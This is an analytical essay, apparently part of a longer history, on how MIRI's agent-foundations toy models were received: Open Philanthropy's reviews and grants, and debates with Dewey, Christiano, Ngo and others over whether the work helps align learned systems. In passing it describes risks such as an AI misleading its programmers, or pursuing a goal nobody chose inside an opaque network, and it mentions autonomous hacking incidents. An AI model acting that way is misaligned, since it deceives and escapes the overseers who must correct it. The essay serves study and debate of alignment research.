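Game theorists still prove new theorems about FairBot and its relatives, but MIRI had hoped for more. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued that foundational research done now would make it easier to develop aligned systems later. People have disagreed about this since at least 2016. Most of them argue about MIRI's theoretical research as a whole, which they call agent foundations or "highly reliable agent design", and rarely mention modal UDT or Botworld. One has to apply their arguments to particular results to see what they imply for the toy models.

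### The 2016 review and the grants

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was then beginning to fund work on risks from AI, did the most thorough outside review. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, partly because Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on some older papers, was now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. MIRI sent five results.

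| Result | Subject | Outside reviewers | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's software for trusting an inner copy of HOL | Self-trust | 1 | Technically impressive |
| A draft on "optimal predictors" | Logical uncertainty | 2 | Very mixed |
| A paper on "inductive coherence" | Logical uncertainty | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| A paper on learning when feedback arrives late | Logical uncertainty | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
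| Logical induction, not yet written up | Logical uncertainty | None | No published rating |

The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them also read each of the first four. MIRI had asked to keep the logical induction result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand the research agenda.

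Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three unsupervised years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time for discussion. The prediction came true, but that doesn't show whether MIRI had made real progress.

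Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. It gave the money mainly for reasons other than the papers, such as MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the alignment problem and the possibility that Open Philanthropy's own assessment was wrong. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date.

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It remained sceptical on balance, but now saw a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that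 a large one would look like an endorsement.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $2.65 million more in 2019 and, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), another $7.7 million the following year. Both times it saw basically the same advantages and drawbacks as before, so the size of the grants is a poor guide to what it thought of the research.

The two assessments are weak evidence about the toy models. Nobody reviewed modal agents, modal UDT or the original Botworld. Only one of the reviewed papers, on HOL, belongs to this history, and it was the paper that most impressed its reviewer. The later enthusiasm was for logical induction, which replaced proofs with probabilities, so it doesn't vindicate the models that relied on proofs.

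Critics of the review have questioned its choice of advisers. One pointed out in 2017 that all four had a background in machine learning or favoured aligning AI through it. Someone else replied that it was hard to name anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy reported that Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work, so simple hostility is unlikely to explain the review's conclusions.

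*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a retrospective on the field, makes the broader accusation that Open Philanthropy let prestige decide where its money went. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times what it gave MIRI, and Ngo thinks it deferred to the research taste of people who did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. Open Philanthropy did hold AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm against MIRI. But it also gave reasons unrelated to prestige, and those need an answer regardless of who holds them.

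### Would other research do the job better?

Dewey gave his reasons in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (Dewey, 2017). He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying descriptions of how an AI system should reason, and he accepted that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20% chance that mature work of MIRI's kind would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if they had done little other alignment research. Taking other research into account, he lowered this to about 10%.

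Dewey instead favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If people would endorse each step of the reasoning, a very harmful decision could come only from a series of endorsed steps. He relied on Christiano's view that a system needs only a vague understanding of people to see that they would not approve of being killed. A training method that only roughly captures what people approve of might therefore be good enough, and it would fit the way people were already building AI.

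A commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his approach was easier to criticise because he was already writing code and pseudocode for it. He added that many of its problems would reappear in MIRI's work. Logical inductors, for example, have reliability problems similar to those of ordinary machine learning.

Researchers later trained language models on human feedback, a method similar to what Dewey had described. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo grants that Christiano was right about where AI was heading, since people have come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But Ngo argues that the research done in the name of this approach mostly made AI more capable, and that training on human feedback helped turn language models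 into ChatGPT. When someone told him that technical AI safety had become surprisingly good, he called the claim bizarre after "all the autonomous hacking incidents".

That is a serious charge against the alternative, but it lends little support to the toy models. If training on human feedback has disappointed, a theory of ideal agents may be more urgently needed than Dewey thought. That wouldn't show that FairBot or modal UDT supplies a useful part of one.

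Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, criticised MIRI on different grounds in the discussion of Ngo's retrospective. He recalled that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher, and took this as evidence that MIRI was bad at strategy and philosophy. Ngo asked whether MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited the plan from around 2013, the absence of any clear retraction, and what a former MIRI researcher had told him later. Ngo also argued that the plan failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve the theoretical problems rather than spend a lot of money and computing power on systems that nobody understood. They were arguing about what MIRI meant to do with its results, which is a separate question from whether the results were useful.

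### Does a sharper problem count as progress?

A commenter on Dewey's essay described MIRI's theoretical work as "more about problem definitions than solutions", partly as praise. They thought MIRI had done the best job of finding problems hidden in the usual ways of describing AI systems. They expected future results to be mostly negative, like the finding that AIXI's behaviour depends on the arbitrary weights it starts with.

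Replying to Dewey, Soares defended this kind of work without claiming that each problem corresponds to a particular disaster. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world will have to deal with it. He compared the mistakes he feared to a decision the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s, which was to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. The choice seemed minor, but it was still causing security holes decades later.

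According to Ngo, the character who speaks for Yudkowsky in his 2018 dialogue about rockets repeatedly warns against drawing direct links from MIRI's research to its possible uses.

Dewey asked for examples of failures that the research would prevent. The answer was a list of dangers, such as a system that misleads its programmers, and the claim that a better general understanding would help with all of them. This is a reasonable belief about basic science, and Dewey mentioned Maxwell, Einstein and Turing as precedents. But a claim this general is very hard to test, because no single failure or success would be strong evidence for or against it. The C example has a similar weakness, since it shows that small early decisions can matter for decades, but not that a theory of ideal programs would have helped anybody identify which decisions to worry about.

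The answer differs by problem. For cooperation between programs, once researchers had stated clearly what was wrong with CliqueBot, they could look for a program without that defect. Slepnev found one, and game theorists have since found others that don't need proofs.

The Löbian obstacle showed exactly which step fails in an obvious argument for trusting a successor. Model polymorphism avoids the obstacle in theory, but nobody finished the robot that was supposed to use it.

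Progress has been slowest on logical counterfactuals. The five-and-ten problem made it much clearer what was missing from Wei Dai's theory, but no one has yet supplied it. Modal UDT failed on a variation of that problem, and agents that reason with probabilities failed on Troll Bridge. Each failure ruled out a design that had looked sensible.

Ruling out a sensible-looking design is progress in mathematics, but it helps prepare for safe AI only if somebody might otherwise have built that design or one that fails in the same way. Nobody was about to release an agent that acts on proofs in Peano Arithmetic, so defenders would need to point to a designer who avoided a mistake because of the five-and-ten problem, or to a real system with a recognisable version of the problem. Critics would have to show that the confusion behind the problem is harmless, for instance because a system can handle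 predictors and copies of itself well without anyone having a theory of logical counterfactuals.

Dewey did credit MIRI's decision theory in another field. He was "pretty sure" that it was a very significant step forward for philosophical decision theory, based mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers and partly on the absence of good objections. The second reason is weaker now, since a critic has published a detailed defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Dewey didn't mention modal UDT or any other runnable model, and philosophers usually state the ideas he praised without provability logic.

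### Do the results survive without unlimited proof search?

Dewey suspected that MIRI's descriptions of ideal reasoning would be too demanding for any practical system. Engineers would have to use approximations, and these might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. He acknowledged that he had not gathered evidence on this, but some of the toy models provide it.

FairBot is the defenders' best example. Critch's theorem shows that two FairBots still cooperate when their searches are limited, as long as the limit is large enough. Almost all the computer scientists who guessed at the answer expected them to defect. Their mistake is a useful warning to critics that people who know a lot about real programs can still be wrong about what an idealised program does when its computation is limited.

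Other results depend on the size of the budget. CUPOD, the agent that defects only on proof of defection, cooperates with its own copy when its budget is small but defects when the budget is large enough. Studying only the unlimited version would therefore lead to the wrong prediction for a small CUPOD. Nobody has yet shown that PrudentBot, the most successful of the 2014 agents, has a bounded version that works.

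Modal UDT does worse, because it can only take its default action when a search ends early. Logical induction doesn't need an unlimited search, but its guarantees hold only in the long run.

Another of Dewey's commenters thought the question itself was the problem. Physical computers have limited resources, and an effective system must decide how to divide them. It would be absurd for it to use as much computation on choosing a brand of oil for its bearings as on deciding whether something is a human being. Deciding how much to use on each question takes computation too. The commenter doubted there was much point in learning to make ineffective systems safe if the lessons didn't apply to effective ones. Dewey was less convinced that this was a promising direction, and someone else observed that other researchers were already studying how to reason about the resources that reasoning uses.

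This objection applies to nearly all the toy models. FairBot has no way to weigh whether a search is worth the computation, and in the 2013 tournament Quinn's program stalled to hurt opponents that didn't manage their time well. To answer the objection, defenders would have to extend a result such as Critch's to agents that choose how long to think, and say how large the computation limits must be for the result to hold. Critics could refute any particular result by proving that it reverses at every limit a real computer could reach. So far, nobody has done either for PrudentBot or modal UDT.

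### Do learned systems have the structure that the models assume?

Dewey's main doubt was whether early advanced AI would look anything like MIRI's formalisms. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. He thought that if such descriptions were going to help with advanced systems, some should already help with existing ones. The closest thing to a success was that two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him they found AIXI inspiring.

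Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as searching a tree of possible moves. He preferred to be judged by the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Researchers often justify machine learning methods with Bayesian arguments, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to become useful in the same way.

MIRI also had a more specific worry about learned systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, searches through possible moves by a method its designers understand. It also contains a neural network that suggests moves, and nobody knows in detail how the network arrives at them. MIRI expected that a much more powerful system would be good at working out the consequences of its actions, and that by default this ability would develop inside the part nobody understands, where it might serve a goal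 nobody chose. With a theory of good reasoning, researchers could try to build the ability into the part they do understand.

This argument does not depend on a capable AI proving theorems, or on people needing the theory to build one. MIRI would have been less worried if people did need the theory. But the argument supports research into reasoning in general and gives no special reason to study FairBot. People on MIRI's side conceded in 2017 that the emphasis on topics such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

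A sceptic can also deny that there is a simple theory to find. This became known as the question of realism about rationality. Participants described a realist as someone who thinks rationality is more like momentum than like an organism's fitness. Momentum has a short formula, mass times velocity, that applies to everything from marbles to planets. Fitness is also a useful idea, but no one can write down a formula for it, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings.

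Some of MIRI's defenders replied that rationality could be more like fitness and still be worth studying, just as the theory of evolution explains a great deal without predicting what will happen to a particular finch. The sceptics answered that such rough understanding might not need the mathematics. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (Rice, 2020) separates the possible reasons for doing the research. One is to become less confused, so that developers can recognise and explain safety problems. Another is to find a theory precise enough to build an agent from. The five-and-ten problem could serve the first purpose even if there is no exact theory of rationality. Modal UDT and the suggester-verifier were attempts at the second, so their value depends much more on the sceptics being wrong.

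Ngo was fairly dismissive of agent foundations during his first five years in AI safety but took it up around 2024. In his retrospective he credits several ideas from the early rationalist community around LessWrong with "very deep insights", including cooperation by Löb's theorem and work on decision theory, anthropics and psychology. He admits that nobody has yet built on these ideas in ways that make their depth obvious. Another early result was a system by Christiano and others that assigns probabilities to its own statements. Ngo reports that a professor of logic considered it good enough for every logic textbook.

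A reader of Ngo's retrospective couldn't see why he thought so highly of such results. The reader argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any simple theory would have to make absurd assumptions. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject always looks messy to those who don't yet understand it. He conceded that some subjects really are messy, but didn't say how to tell in advance whether intelligence is one of them.

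Others argued over whether theory can come before a working technology at all. One commenter noted that the steam engine preceded thermodynamics by more than a century, and that scientists needed real engines to measure. Another answered that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat, but added that Black was closer to an experimenter than to a modern theorist. MIRI had no advanced agents to measure the way Black measured hot water.

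A commenter who had contributed to this work saw little connection between agent foundations and the alignment of the AI systems that people are now developing. He must be Slepnev, since he mentioned that the paper on Löbian cooperation cites him for its main result. He called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and said that he disliked overselling it.

Slepnev's judgement seems right about how the agents in the toy models reason. A neural network doesn't choose its actions by searching for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, so a large language model won't necessarily act on a spurious proof or cooperate for FairBot's reasons. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, language models wrote programs to play against each other, and the programs soon relied mostly on earlier moves rather than on reading code.

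The models make other assumptions that fit learned systems much better. A trained network is a file that its owner can copy, run to see what it will do, and change. Two copies may also have to deal with each other. These are the conditions in Newcomb's problem and in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, and they hold whether or not anybody can interpret the network. Botworld's lesson also applies to any physical machine, because somebody can always tamper with the hardware. The situations in the toy models therefore carry over better than the agents do. Oesterheld's program, for example, deals with the same problem as FairBot but uses simulation instead of proofs.

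Ngo now hopes to use agent foundations to align neural networks that other people build without it. He said he liked some recent work on multi-agent games and on defining agents through causal diagrams, and he would count both as agent foundations. But that work doesn't necessarily require anything from Botworld or modal logic.

Dewey had suggested in the discussion of his essay that a better test would be to see whether MIRI's theory could show how a system like AlphaGo might fail. AlphaGo has to estimate the result of a calculation that is too long to finish, which is a form of logical uncertainty. A successful prediction would be strong evidence for the defenders, but Ngo's sympathetic retrospective contains none. The sceptics would have to show that learned systems handle uncertainty, copies and predictors in ways that have no useful general description. That is much harder, and the lack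 of successes so far is not enough to show it.

### Did running code add anything?

Hardly anyone in these debates discusses the software. The closest complaint came from one of Dewey's commenters, who said MIRI's research had "no empirical feedback mechanisms" and promised to pay more attention when a theoretical paper on AI safety proposed an experiment that could disprove its own theory. Dewey thought MIRI could get more feedback by trying its theories on existing AI systems.

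Programs did give MIRI's researchers another kind of feedback. The Haskell program for modal agents helped them find PrudentBot, which they had failed to find with pen and paper, and later exposed a mistake in a whiteboard proof about Newcomb's problem. But the program could only check whether a conclusion followed from the definitions, not whether the definitions had anything to do with real AI systems.

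The original Botworld added less, since no run of the program could settle the dispute about AIXItl. Writing down the rules did force Soares and Fallenstein to make the example exact, but a careful description of the game might have done nearly as well.

Building a version of Botworld in a proof assistant taught Kumar and Fallenstein how much work the method takes, which they could not have learned on paper. Kumar's estimate of four more person-years bears directly on Dewey's worry that MIRI's ideas would be too demanding to use. It counts against the method as a practical route to safe AI in the near future, but it does not show that the theory is wrong, and some of the tools that were missing in 2017 now exist.

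Another commenter on Dewey's essay suggested a more modest use for formal models, taken from ordinary software. When several processes share the same data, they can easily corrupt it or wait for each other forever. Engineers therefore use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen sooner or later, to specify how the processes should behave. The specification covers only this part of the program, which people find hard to get right, and leaves out others, such as memory use and what appears on the screen. Engineers can then check the finished program against the specification.

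Dewey found the comparison interesting. It fits the suggester-verifier well, since the checker doesn't need a theory of how the suggester works, but it fits modal UDT badly, because modal UDT was meant to be the whole decision procedure. To show that the comparison holds, someone would have to put a verified checker around a learned system, state a safety condition that matters in practice, and show that the system can still do useful work. This would give critics actual failures and running times to discuss.
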